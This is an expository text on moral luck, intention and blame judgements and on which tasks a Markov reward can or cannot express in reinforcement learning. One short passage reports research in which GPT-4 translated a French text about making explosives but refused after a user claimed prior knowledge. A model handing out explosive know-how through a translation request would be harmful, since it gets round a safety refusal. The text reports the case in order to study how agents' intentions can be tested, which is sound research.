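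Whether the record is worth keeping depends on why deliberation matters. If Williams is right about marriage, the extra thought is a fault in itself. But if people object to deliberation because it suggests that someone could be bought, a designer can test for that directly by offering the agent large temptations, and could then let it think about the four other patients. The wallet experiment supports this second explanation, at least for judgements about strangers, because the speed of each man's decision made no difference to readers' judgements after accounting for how certain they believed he was.

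## How far do intentions and luck decide moral judgement?

Two people can be equally sure of what they are doing and equally careless, yet do very different amounts of harm. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman 2008) opens with two men, Hal and Peter, who drink too much at a bar and drive home. Both lose control on the slippery road. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine for drunk driving, while Peter could face two and a half to 15 years in prison.

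### The problem of moral luck

Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem moral luck in a pair of essays in the 1970s. One of Williams's cases is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a kind of regret that a bystander doesn't, and we would think it odd if he didn't. Nagel added careless drivers, like Hal and Peter, and asked whether other people may blame one more than the other.

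According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), the problem arises because most people find the Control Principle compelling, which holds that we can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess them for depends on factors under their control. If that is right, we shouldn't assess two people differently when they differ only by luck. Hal had no more control than Peter over where the girl was playing. But a $250 fine seems far too little for killing her, and 15 years seems far too much for hitting a tree.

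Adam Smith thought that all praise and blame ultimately belong to the intention, which would make Hal and Peter equally to blame. Nagel pointed out that luck affects intentions too. A German who collaborated with the Nazis might have led an exemplary life if his employer had sent him to Argentina in 1929. Nagel thought that if we set aside everything that depends on circumstances, upbringing and temperament, nothing is left to judge. Michael Zimmerman's less drastic answer is that Peter is to blame for more things than Hal, because Peter is to blame for a death, but not to a higher degree.

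The law doesn't settle how much intentions and luck matter, because legal approaches to failed attempts differ. American courts punish murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the attempt failed only because the victim tripped as the bullet arrived. But the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, recommends the same punishment for some attempts as for the completed crimes.

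### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman suspected that people use different information to decide how wrong an act is and how much punishment it deserves. In one of his stories, Jenny is welding a piece of metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. The story has eight versions, which vary whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will reach it, and whether she burns it or her partner happens to let go. Separate groups of 160 online volunteers answered one question each about such stories. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each factor explained.

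| Question | What she believed | What she wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The burn hardly affected how wrong people thought Jenny's act was, but it substantially affected blame and punishment. Her beliefs mattered more than her wishes throughout. Cushman finds this sensible, since it is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisonous, even if you don't wish the guest any harm. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026), a review of this research, also concludes that people rely mainly on mental states when they judge wrongness. It adds that people sometimes infer what the agent had in mind from the outcome.

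Cushman explains the pattern with two separate mental processes. In the first, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the second, they start from an act and consider the mental state of the person who did it. People use only the second process to judge whether an act was wrong, but they use both to decide blame and punishment.

Cushman tested this with a strange prediction. In his example, Jenny tries to burn her partner, who lets go in time but then picks up another piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. If Cushman is right, people should blame Jenny less than if nobody had got hurt. When there is a burn, people look for its cause and find that it wasn't Jenny. Without one, they have no cause to look for and judge her only by her bad intention. People did blame her less when her partner was burned, and wanted to punish her less, while their ratings of wrongness fell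 only slightly. This is hard to explain if people simply combine intention and harm into one judgement.

The two processes should conflict when people judge accidents, because the agent caused the harm but didn't intend it. Cushman cites a brain-imaging study by Liane Young and colleagues (2007) that found signs of mental conflict when people judged accidental harm, but not when they judged other cases. In one of the study's stories, Grace stirs a white powder into a friend's coffee. People judged her more harshly when she thought the powder was poison but it was sugar than when she thought it was sugar but it was poison. Young and Saxe (2011) similarly contrast a hunter who aims at his partner with one who aims at a bird but hits his partner. People generally forgive the second hunter.

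### Paying for an unlucky roll

Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) used real money in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* because ratings have no financial consequences. Player 1 chose one of three dice and rolled it to divide $10 between herself and Player 2. Four faces of the selfish die gave her everything, one split the money equally, and one gave it all to Player 2. Of the other two dice, one favoured an equal split and the other a generous one. Her choice of die showed what she wanted, but any die could produce any result. Player 2 could then add up to $9 to her payoff or take up to $9 away, at no cost to himself.

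On average, Player 2 gave $4.29 less after a selfish result than after an equal split, but only $1.47 less when Player 1 had chosen the selfish die rather than the fair one. Player 2 therefore gave less to someone who chose the fair die but rolled a selfish result than to someone who chose the selfish die but rolled an equal split. Of the 30 people in Player 2's position, 11 responded only to the result and 14 to both the result and the choice of die. Nobody responded to the choice alone, and the other five gave the maximum every time.

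Some of this difference was only Player 2 evening out the money. In a version where Player 1 had to roll an ordinary die with equal chances of each result, Player 2 still gave $2.17 less after a selfish result than after an equal split. Cushman and colleagues attribute the rest, about half of the $4.29, to holding people responsible for bad results that they partly controlled. Player 2 showed no such extra response to generous results.

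Punishing somebody is different from deciding whether to deal with her again. *To Punish or to Leave* (2015), which adapts the dice game, argues that partner choice should depend on intentions, because intentions predict future behaviour better than accidents do. A passenger choosing between Hal and Peter for a lift next week would have no reason to prefer Hal.

### Both cases side by side

In most of this research, each participant sees either the lucky case or the unlucky one, so nobody has to decide whether the two deserve the same judgement. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, compared this design with one in which each participant sees both cases. In their story, a mother running a bath for her two-year-old son leaves him standing beside it for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version the mother, Anna, returns to find her son drowned, and in the other,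 Beth finds hers where she left him.

One group of 196 people each read about only one mother, and another group of 95 read about both. The effect sizes below are the differences between the two mothers' average ratings, in standard deviations.

| Judgement | Effect, one mother | Effect, both mothers | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
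| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of moral luck doesn't arise, because most people don't think luck makes a difference when they see a lucky and an unlucky case side by side. They also disagree with Cushman about blame. In their results, judgements of blame follow the same pattern as judgements of wrongness rather than judgements of punishment.

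They then studied 566 people to find out why outcomes matter to those who see only one mother. Readers credited Anna and Beth with the same knowledge of the danger. But they put the probability of an accident at 59% on average if the boy had drowned and 47% if he hadn't, and were more inclined to say that Anna should have foreseen it. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from hindsight. This may also explain why outcomes affected wrongness here but hardly did in Cushman's study. Cushman told his readers whether Jenny expected to cause harm, but Anna's readers had to work out how careless she was. Nobes and colleagues (2023) note that most studies vary only intention and outcome, and leave out negligence.

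The result for blame is less decisive than it looks. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy each mother was "for leaving her son alone", which both did. Someone who agrees with Zimmerman that Anna is also to blame for a death could still rate them equally. As Kneer and Machery say, people in ordinary life rarely compare what happened with what might have happened, so a juror is more like a reader who is told only about Anna.

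The effect on punishment is harder to explain by hindsight. Over a third of the people who compared the mothers still wanted to punish them differently. In the dice game, every Player 2 set his responses to all nine combinations of die and result in advance, knowing the odds, and bad luck still cost Player 1 money. Some people apparently think punishment should depend on results, even when they see the lucky case next to the unlucky one.

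Most of these participants were American. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016) compared eight small-scale societies, including hunter-gatherers and herders, with two Western communities. People in all ten took intentions into account to some extent, but the weight they gave them varied widely with the society and the type of wrongdoing. A society that gives intentions little weight may still understand them. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, report that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and that the whole community must then repair the damage. The same people distinguish deliberate from accidental wrongs, including in cases of incest, but blame isn't their main concern about incest.

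### When is a harm intended?

A reward can't depend on intentions until they are defined. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test based on an agent's reasons. Under this test, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that same outcome under some other action would have made that action just as good for the agent.

In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to him, and the trouble and risk of lighting the fire count as −1. Now add Dan, who sells cars and whose own garage is uninsured. He lights the same fire next to the same car because Alice will then buy a new one from him, at a profit of 10. Burning his garage is worth 9 to each man, and leaving it alone is worth 0.

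To test whether a set of outcomes $Y$ was intended, we hold $Y$ fixed at what the fire would have produced and ask whether leaving the garage alone would then be at least as good:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{fire}] \le \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{no fire, but } Y \text{ as the fire would have left it}].$$

If Bob were going to get the insurance money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, which is more than 9, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would still be worth 0 to him, so he didn't intend to destroy it. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway in Dan's case, he would make the sale, and leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, so he intended to destroy the car as a means of selling another. The two histories are the same until the fire goes out. Cushman and Young (2011) found that people judge harm used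 as a means more severely than harm that is a side effect, largely because they see it as more intentional.

The test needs adjusting when an agent has several reasons to act. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives the example of Louis, who plants a bomb because he wants two people dead. If one were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill the other, so neither death passes the test alone. The paper's definition, and the one Ward and colleagues base on it, therefore use the smallest set of outcomes that would remove the agent's reason to act if they were going to happen anyway. Every outcome in that set counts as intended. Here the set contains both deaths, but not a broken window that Louis didn't care about.

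Even so, the answer can depend on how someone describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless an agent diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, the agent intended the collision but not the death, because the collision is what stops the trolley. If a single variable covers both, the agent intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is right for someone who can't imagine the man surviving. One worry is that a killer could avoid intending a death by describing it in finer detail.

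Ward and colleagues find a different fault in the earlier definition, which counts an outcome as intended only if it is the best the agent thinks possible. They imagine a system that recommends videos and earns more the longer people watch. Its best possible outcome may be that the viewer falls asleep with the app running, an outcome it can't influence. The earlier definition implies that the system intends this and doesn't intend the viewing that its recommendations cause, while Ward and colleagues' definition implies the reverse.

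### Rewarding outcomes or conduct

Suppose that driving home drunk saves Hal and Peter each a taxi fare worth 0.5 but has a 1/1,000 chance of killing somebody, and that a death brings a penalty of 1,000. Hal's return is 0.5 and Peter's is −999.5, although they followed the same policy. The expected return of that policy is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, compared with 0 for taking a taxi. A reward based on outcomes therefore gives the right policy the higher expected return, but neither driver's actual return is a fair judgement of him.

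It can also mislead a learner. An agent that drives drunk 100 times has about a 90% chance of never killing anybody. In that case it collects a total reward of 50 and has no experience that would lead it to take a taxi instead.

A designer can remove the luck by charging 1 for driving drunk and nothing for the accident. The expected return stays the same, and Hal and Peter both score −0.5. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness removes luck in much the same way. It measures how much likelier an act made the harm than an alternative would have, and reduces the result if the alternative was costly:

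$$\left(\Pr(\text{death} \mid \text{drive}) - \Pr(\text{death} \mid \text{taxi})\right) \times \frac{N - \text{extra cost of taxi}}{N}.$$

A larger $N$ makes cost less of an excuse. With $N = 10$, and if the taxi carries no risk, each man's degree of blameworthiness is 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.00095. They would use the probability that a driver ought to have had in mind, so Hal can't excuse himself by saying he felt fine to drive. But this requires someone to know that probability, whereas penalizing deaths only requires noticing them. And anyone who thinks Peter deserves more punishment, or owes the girl's family something Hal doesn't, will want the death to count as well.

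Penalizing conduct doesn't help with Grace, who stirs sugar into her friend's coffee believing it is poison. Another woman might stir in the same sugar to sweeten the coffee. If somebody had told Grace that the powder was poison, a long enough record would include that. But if she misremembered which jar was which, the two women's external histories can be identical. They then get the same reward, like the two people who returned the wallets, even though only Grace meant to kill her friend.

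The designer could add beliefs and desires to the state if they were observable. Ward and colleagues suggest looking instead at how behaviour changes with circumstances. If an agent stops doing something once an outcome is guaranteed, that outcome was probably its reason. Grace would leave the coffee alone if she learnt that her friend was about to die anyway, whereas the other woman might still add the sugar. An agent's reason, like a hiker's ability to turn back, depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, so we can't infer it from one history.

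Circumstances are easier to change for software than for Grace. Ward and colleagues apply the test to an agent that had learnt a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so collecting the coin hadn't been its reason for going there. Ward and colleagues also asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin. GPT-4 said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When told that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin, which suggests that it gave its first answer to get help to the user.

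But the test can give the wrong answer when a change affects more than one thing. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, then refused the same request when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about.

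## Which tasks can no Markov reward express?

In the coin example, no Markov reward could favour repaying only the loans. To find out which other tasks have this problem, we need to define a task without mentioning reward, since otherwise a reward would express every task by definition. Abel and colleagues therefore suppose that a designer first decides what she wants the agent to do, and then looks for a reward that the agent maximizes by doing it. They propose three ways to state what she wants, and prove that each allows tasks that no Markov reward can express.

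### Three definitions of a task

Suppose a gardening robot plants a front bed and then a back bed, and can put roses (1) or tulips (2) in each. The state is the bed it has reached. A deterministic stationary policy fixes one plant for each bed, so there are four such policies, written 11, 12, 21 and 22 with the front bed first.

A set of acceptable policies divides policies into good and bad. If the owner wants one bed of each flower, the set is {12, 21}. On the strict test, a reward expresses the set if every policy in it earns the highest possible expected return and every other policy earns less. A looser test lets the acceptable policies earn different amounts, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one.

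The two tests can give different results. Suppose the owner will accept anything except two beds of tulips. A reward of 1 for each bed of roses passes the looser test, because 11, 12, 21 and 22 then have returns of 2, 1, 1 and 0 (ignoring discounting). No reward passes the strict test, because if 12 and 21 are both optimal, tulips are an optimal choice in either bed, so planting them in both is optimal too.

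An ordering ranks policies from better to worse, and may leave some pairs unranked. The owner could rank a mixed garden above two beds of roses, and two beds of roses above two beds of tulips. Abel and colleagues want this extra detail because a goal such as "reach the exit" doesn't specify whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still.

An ordering of trajectories ranks histories of a fixed length rather than policies. For example, it can rank reaching the goal safely within thirty steps first, and reaching a halfway point within twenty steps second. A reward expresses the ordering if ranking the histories by their returns gives the same order.

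### Exactly one bed of roses

A Markov reward gives one number to each combination of bed and plant. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be what roses and tulips in the front bed add to the return, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ what they add in the back bed. The robot visits both beds whatever it plants, so

$$V(12) + V(21) = (f_1 + b_2) + (f_2 + b_1) = (f_1 + b_1) + (f_2 + b_2) = V(11) + V(22).$$

If 12 and 21 both earn the maximum $M$, then 11 and 22 earn $2M$ between them. Neither can earn more than $M$, so both earn exactly $M$. Any reward that makes the two mixed gardens optimal therefore makes all four optimal. No reward can pass the looser test either, because if 12 and 21 each earned more than both 11 and 22, their total would be larger, and the two totals must be equal.

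This proof assumes that the robot's choices don't affect how often, or when, it visits each bed. Another argument doesn't need this assumption. If a policy isn't optimal, changing its action in some single state produces a policy that is at least as good from every starting point. Suppose 12 is optimal and 21 is worse from some starting point. The only policies one change away from 21 are 11 and 22, so at least one of these unacceptable gardens is at least as good as 21. If 21 is instead as good as 12 from every starting point, both plants are optimal in both beds, so all four gardens are again optimal. Abel and colleagues accordingly find that the designer can't make the task expressible by choosing a different discount factor or by changing where the actions lead.

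No Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" either, for the same reason. On a grid where the state is only the agent's position, the acceptable policies are always north, always east, always south and always west. If always north and always east are both optimal, then both moves are optimal on every square, so a policy that switches between them is also optimal, even though it changes direction.

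Skalse and Abate give the general rule for the strict test. A reward can make exactly the policies in a set optimal only if the set consists of all policies that choose from a list of permitted actions in each state. "Roses or tulips in either bed" describes such a set, but "one of each" doesn't. The rule also means no reward can require randomness. If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal, then always playing rock is optimal too.

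In a second counterexample from Abel and colleagues, the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so no reward can separate them. Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), treat two such policies as interchangeable because they lead to the same outcomes. That is reasonable when judging a garden, but less so when judging people partly by what they would have done, as in the cases of intention.

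The theorem is that *some* environments have inexpressible tasks. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate it for any finite environment, which is too strong. For example, if the robot has only one bed to plant, the owner can give a reward of 1 for each flower she accepts and 0 for the rest, so a Markov reward can express every set of acceptable policies.

### A program that finds the reward

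A designer doesn't have to search for a counterexample by hand. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted. Its expected return is then

$$V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

In a known environment, the designer can calculate every $\rho_\pi$, so requiring one policy to beat another by at least ε gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of such inequalities, either finds rewards with a positive ε or shows that there aren't any. For the garden, the strict test requires $V(12) = V(21)$, $V(12) \ge V(11) + ε$ and $V(12) \ge V(22) + ε$. Adding the two inequalities and using the identity above leaves $0 \ge 2ε$, which is false for any positive ε, so no suitable reward exists.

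For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with what Abel and colleagues call the fringe, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state, rather than with every unacceptable policy. With four states and three actions there are 3⁴ = 81 deterministic policies, but each differs from only eight others in a single state. This works because one can improve any policy to an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, so a path from an unacceptable policy to the optimum must pass through the fringe.

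The program runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of its input. But the input can be enormous: a complete ordering of the deterministic policies for ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰ entries, or about a million, and for twenty states it has about a trillion. The designer must also know the exact probabilities of moving between states, and the rewards must be free to take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that finding a reward for a policy ordering is NP-hard if rewards can only be 0 or 1, so no known method for that problem is fast on every large case.

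### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues used the program to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many could be expressed by a Markov reward. By default, the environment had four states, three actions and a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two policies. They varied these features, as well as how random the environment was and how much the acceptable policies differed from each other.

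In nearly every setting, some sets of policies had no Markov reward that expressed them. More sets passed the looser test than the strict one. The share that passed fell as the sets grew larger and, most strikingly, as the policies in a set became less alike. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may depend on the environments they chose.

Counting explains part of this result. If every policy visits every state, a reward can make two policies optimal and no others only if they differ in a single state. Eight of the 80 policies that could be paired with a given policy differ from it in just one state, so a random pair should pass the strict test about one time in ten. But the tasks people care about aren't random sets of policies. "Never step into the fire", for example, permits every policy that avoids certain moves on certain squares, and a reward can express it easily. The experiment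 shows that tasks no Markov reward can express aren't rare among all possible tasks, but it can't show how often human values involve such tasks.

In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues gave the program two acceptable policies for a small grid with a goal, a fire and a floor so slippery that 35% of moves went sideways. Both policies were extremely cautious near the fire, moving the agent in a safe direction until it slipped the right way. A standard learning algorithm soon found one of them using the program's reward. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned slightly different behaviour, because that reward favours different policies.

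### Why one optimal policy is not enough

If the owner of the garden picks one of the two mixed gardens, say 12, a Markov reward can express her choice. She can give a reward of 0 for roses in front and tulips behind, and −1 for anything else. The same method can make any single deterministic stationary policy the only optimal one, in any environment where the alternatives matter. Markov reward can therefore express any task defined as a single policy of this kind.

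Skalse and Abate think this requirement is too weak, because agents in complex environments rarely find the optimal policy. The reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they do find. For example, a care robot might face a thousand equally common situations and receive a reward of −1 whenever it departs from the ideal action. One learnt policy departs in ten of them, each time by putting a cup in the wrong cupboard. Another departs in one, by giving a patient the wrong medicine. The reward ranks the second policy higher. The designer also had to know the right action in all thousand situations to write this reward, so she could have programmed the robot directly.

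Skalse and Abate require a reward to reproduce the whole ordering of stationary policies, including those that choose actions at random. This demanding standard makes their negative results easier to prove. A designer who needs only a few comparisons between policies to be correct may be able to use a reward that doesn't meet it.

### Several goals at once

Their first theorem concerns agents with several goals. Let $J_1, \dots, J_k$ be a policy's expected returns under $k$ separate rewards, and suppose that the overall ranking of policies depends only on these numbers. A single Markov reward can reproduce that ranking only if a weighted sum can:

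$$J = w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2 + \dots + w_k J_k.$$

Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children is a simple case. Let $J_1$ be Abigail's chance of getting the treat and $J_2$ Benjamin's, and suppose the mother ranks policies by the smaller of the two. Giving the treat to either child outright scores 0, and tossing a coin scores ½. Under a weighted sum, the toss is worth $(w_1 + w_2)/2$, which is never more than the larger weight, so it can't beat giving the treat to the child with that weight. Skalse and Abate compare their theorem to one John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Roughly, if a group's expected utility depends only on its members' expected utilities, it must be a weighted sum of them.

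The same limit applies to constraints. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) gives the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget. Suppose a day's foraging brings 10 units of food and a 2% risk of death, and the budget is 1% a day. The best policy is to forage on half the days, chosen at random. If a designer instead subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of risk, a day's foraging is worth 10 − 0.02λ. The animal then forages every day if λ is below 500 and never if it is above, while at exactly 500 all policies tie.

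Markov rewards also cannot express absolute priorities, such as putting promises first and using money only to break ties, if policies can randomise arbitrarily finely. Suppose a robot can earn an extra £1 by raising the probability of a broken promise by $q$. The absolute priority forbids this for every positive $q$, but a penalty of $W$ for breaking a promise allows it whenever $qW < 1$, so no finite penalty works for every $q$. If the robot can use only deterministic policies, a finite environment has finitely many of them. There is then a smallest nonzero difference in risk between policies, and a large enough penalty reproduces the absolute priority.

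Several Markov rewards together may express a task that no single one can. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that for every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, some list of Markov rewards picks out that set. In the garden, one reward can count beds of roses and another beds of tulips, with the rule that each count must average at least 1. The policies 12 and 21 pass, and 11 and 22 fail. But a robot that tosses a coin at each bed also passes, even though it plants the same flower twice half the time. An owner who wants one of each in every garden therefore needs something other than a condition on averages.

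### Playing it safe

Skalse and Abate's second theorem is about risk. Most people would rather have a certain 5 than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists usually model this preference by applying a curve that flattens out, such as the square root, to the total. The certain 5 is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66. A designer might hope to build the curve into the reward, so that an agent maximising the expected return from the new reward would be cautious about the return from the original.

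The theorem rules this out if γ is at least 0.5. Let $G_1$ and $G_2$ be the returns of any history under two Markov rewards. If they rank all conceivable histories in the same order, then

$$G_1 = a + b\,G_2, \quad b > 0.$$

So a designer who keeps the order can only stretch the scale or shift it, and neither makes an agent more cautious.

For example, suppose γ = 0.5 and each step earns 0, 1 or 3. An endless run of 1s has a return of 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2. The history 0, 3, 0, 3, … also has a return of 3 × (½ + ⅛ + …) = 2. Taking the square root of each reward leaves 0 and 1 unchanged but reduces 3 to 1.73. The run of 1s still earns 2, but the alternating history now earns only 1.15, so the two histories no longer tie. The designer can restore the tie only by shrinking the 1 in the same proportion as the 3, which just rescales the original rewards.

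Skalse and Abate leave open whether γ has to be at least 0.5, but some lower limit is necessary. With γ = 0.1 and the same three rewards, each reward becomes a digit of the return, so rewards of 1, 3 and 0 give 1.30. The first step at which two histories differ then decides which return is larger, so replacing every 3 with a 2 changes the gaps between returns but not their order. Designers rarely discount this steeply, though, and typically set γ to 0.9 or more.

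The theorem also considers every conceivable sequence of steps, many of which may be impossible in a particular environment. If the environment branches like a tree and every history ends in its own final state, that state identifies the whole history, so a designer can give each history any reward she likes. Skalse and Abate reply that she would have to know the tree in detail, and that the reward would stop working in a different environment.

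### Being able to go back

Skalse and Abate's third theorem concerns that dependence on a particular environment. They define a modal reward, $R^\Diamond(s, a, \tau)$, which depends on the state, the action and τ, the rule that determines where each action leads. It can therefore penalise an agent for entering a place with no way back. For each known τ, an ordinary reward can have the same effect by penalising a list of those places. But no single ordinary reward works for every τ, unless the modal reward doesn't really depend on τ.

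The hiker who must always be able to return should receive no penalty for walking to the hut on a coast where the path stays open, but should receive one on a coast where the tide cuts the path off. A reward function whose only input is "walks to the hut" must give the same number on both coasts.

Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that a task may have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. In their example, the agent should take action 1 in the left-hand state and action 2 in the right-hand one. This keeps it on the left in one environment and on the right in the other, where the actions have the opposite effects. A reward that depends only on the state would have to favour left in the first environment and right in the second. Their proof covers only such rewards, and the example depends on that restriction, because a reward of 1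 for the prescribed action in each state works in both environments. Rewarding actions does not help with the hiker, because the correct action at the start of the path differs between the coasts.

Skalse and Abate sketch a way for an agent to learn modal tasks in an unknown environment. While learning its main task, the agent would also estimate how well it could get back to the start from each state. The algorithm would scale the main reward by that estimate, so a state with no way back would earn nothing. They haven't tested this method. Their formula would also need care when rewards are negative, such as −1 per stroke in golf, because the agent could then do better by getting stuck where every step earns 0.

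They argue that such tasks are worth the effort because they can make agents more robust. If a simulation underestimates some danger, an agent that has learnt to keep away from states close to disaster has a margin for error in the real world, which an agent that has learnt to avoid only the disaster itself may lack.

### Tasks that need a memory

Most of these theorems concern tasks that have acceptable stationary policies, as the garden and the grid do. A robot that always goes north needs no memory to do what its designer wants, but the reward can't rule out the zigzags. A promise often requires behaviour that no stationary policy can produce, so most of these theorems don't prove that Markov rewards can't express promises.

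In the coin example, the only deterministic stationary policies are to keep every coin and to hand every coin over. A Markov reward can make either or both of them optimal, so it can express every set of acceptable policies and every ordering of them. By that standard, Markov reward has no limitation here, but the standard covers only these two policies, and the promise-keeper follows neither.

Of Abel and colleagues' three definitions, only the ordering of trajectories covers her. Their proof for trajectories uses the same algebra as the garden. With $G$ for the return of each history,

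$$G(\text{loan, repay}) + G(\text{gift, keep}) = G(\text{loan, keep}) + G(\text{gift, hand over}),$$

so the two histories in which she acts well can't both beat the two in which she doesn't.

| Task | Can a stationary policy do it? | What the Markov reward can't do |
|---|---|---|
| One bed of each flower | Yes | Exclude the other gardens |
| Always the same direction | Yes | Exclude zigzags |
| Non-linear mixture of expected returns | Yes, sometimes only by choosing at random | Rank the policies correctly |
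| Avoiding risk to the total | Not always | Apply a curve to the return |
| Repaying only the loans | No, if the state omits the loan | Favour the right histories |
| Staying able to return | Yes, in a known environment | Work in every environment |

The third row departs from the explanation given by Skalse and Abate, who suggest that an agent maximising the smaller of two returns may need to remember how much of each it has already received. It doesn't need to if the returns are *expected* returns with a single discount factor, because a stationary randomised policy can match any expected returns that a policy with memory achieves. Memory becomes necessary when the actual totals matter. If a parent hands out two doughnuts by tossing a coin for each, each child gets one on average, but half the time one child gets both. The parent can avoid this by giving the second doughnut to the child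 who missed the first, but a policy that depends only on how many doughnuts are left can't do that.

Risk aversion can require memory for a similar reason. Suppose an agent's utility is the square root of its total earnings, and it must choose between a certain 5 and an even chance of 11 or nothing. If it has earned nothing so far, it should take the 5. If it has already earned 100, it should gamble, because the certain option has a utility of √105 ≈ 10.25 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 10.27. No stationary policy can do both when the state doesn't record earlier earnings. Abel and Ho describe work by Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) that keeps a running stock of earlier earnings, which allows goals such as holding the return within a given range.

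Combining goals with different discount factors can also require memory, as Skalse and Abate note in discussing a 2022 result by Silviu Pitis and colleagues. Suppose that each day a robot can do either a job worth 1 to Ben or a job worth 0.5 to Carla, and that Ben's benefits shrink by half with each day of delay while Carla's shrink by a tenth. To maximise the sum of their benefits, the robot should work for Ben on the first day, when his job is worth 1 and hers 0.5, and on the second, when his is worth 0.5 and hers 0.45. From the third day on, it should work for Carla, because her job is then worth 0.405 and Ben's only 0.25. The state doesn't include the date, so the robot has to remember how many days have passed to know when to switch.

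A designer can add missing memory, for instance with a reward machine, and *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* points out that standard learning algorithms then work again. Using only stationary policies can lower the reward and increase computing time. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies problems with constraints on parts of a process. Under ordinary constraints on expected totals, some stationary policy is still optimal, but in one of the paper's examples a policy with memory satisfies every constraint and earns γ/2, more than any stationary policy that satisfies them. Finding even an approximately best stationary policy for such problems is NP-hard. Allowing policies to use the history avoids both the loss of reward and the NP-hardness.

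## When is a Markov reward enough?

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis of 2004 holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, list it among three dogmas that have shaped the field. Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, reject it because Markov rewards cannot express some tasks. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues identify five requirements that someone's preferences must meet for a Markov reward to express them, without accepting or rejecting the hypothesis. A promise-keeper meets the four requirements that come from economics but violates the fifth.

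### Preferences over whole histories

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when choosing between gambles amounts to maximising the average of some number. They needed four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, she prefers an apple to chocolate.
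- Independence: if she prefers an apple to a banana, she also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to a coin toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the banana is her middle choice, there are some odds at which a gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good to her as a banana for certain.

Anyone who satisfies these axioms ranks gambles by expected utility, and her utilities are fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit.

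The outcomes can be whole histories, such as "borrowed a coin, kept it", as well as fruit. In the coin example, keeping a borrowed coin is worth −3, keeping a gift is worth 1, and handing the coin over is worth 0 either way. Someone who ranks gambles by the average of these numbers satisfies all four axioms, so the axioms give no reason to call her irrational.

Bowling and colleagues point out that any such utility can be turned into a reward. If $h$ is the history so far and $t$ is the next step, the reward is the change in utility that the step brings:

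$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h).$$

These changes add up to the utility of the whole history. The four axioms therefore make the reward hypothesis almost trivially true if the reward can depend on everything that came before. But an agent with limited memory may not be able to compute such a reward.

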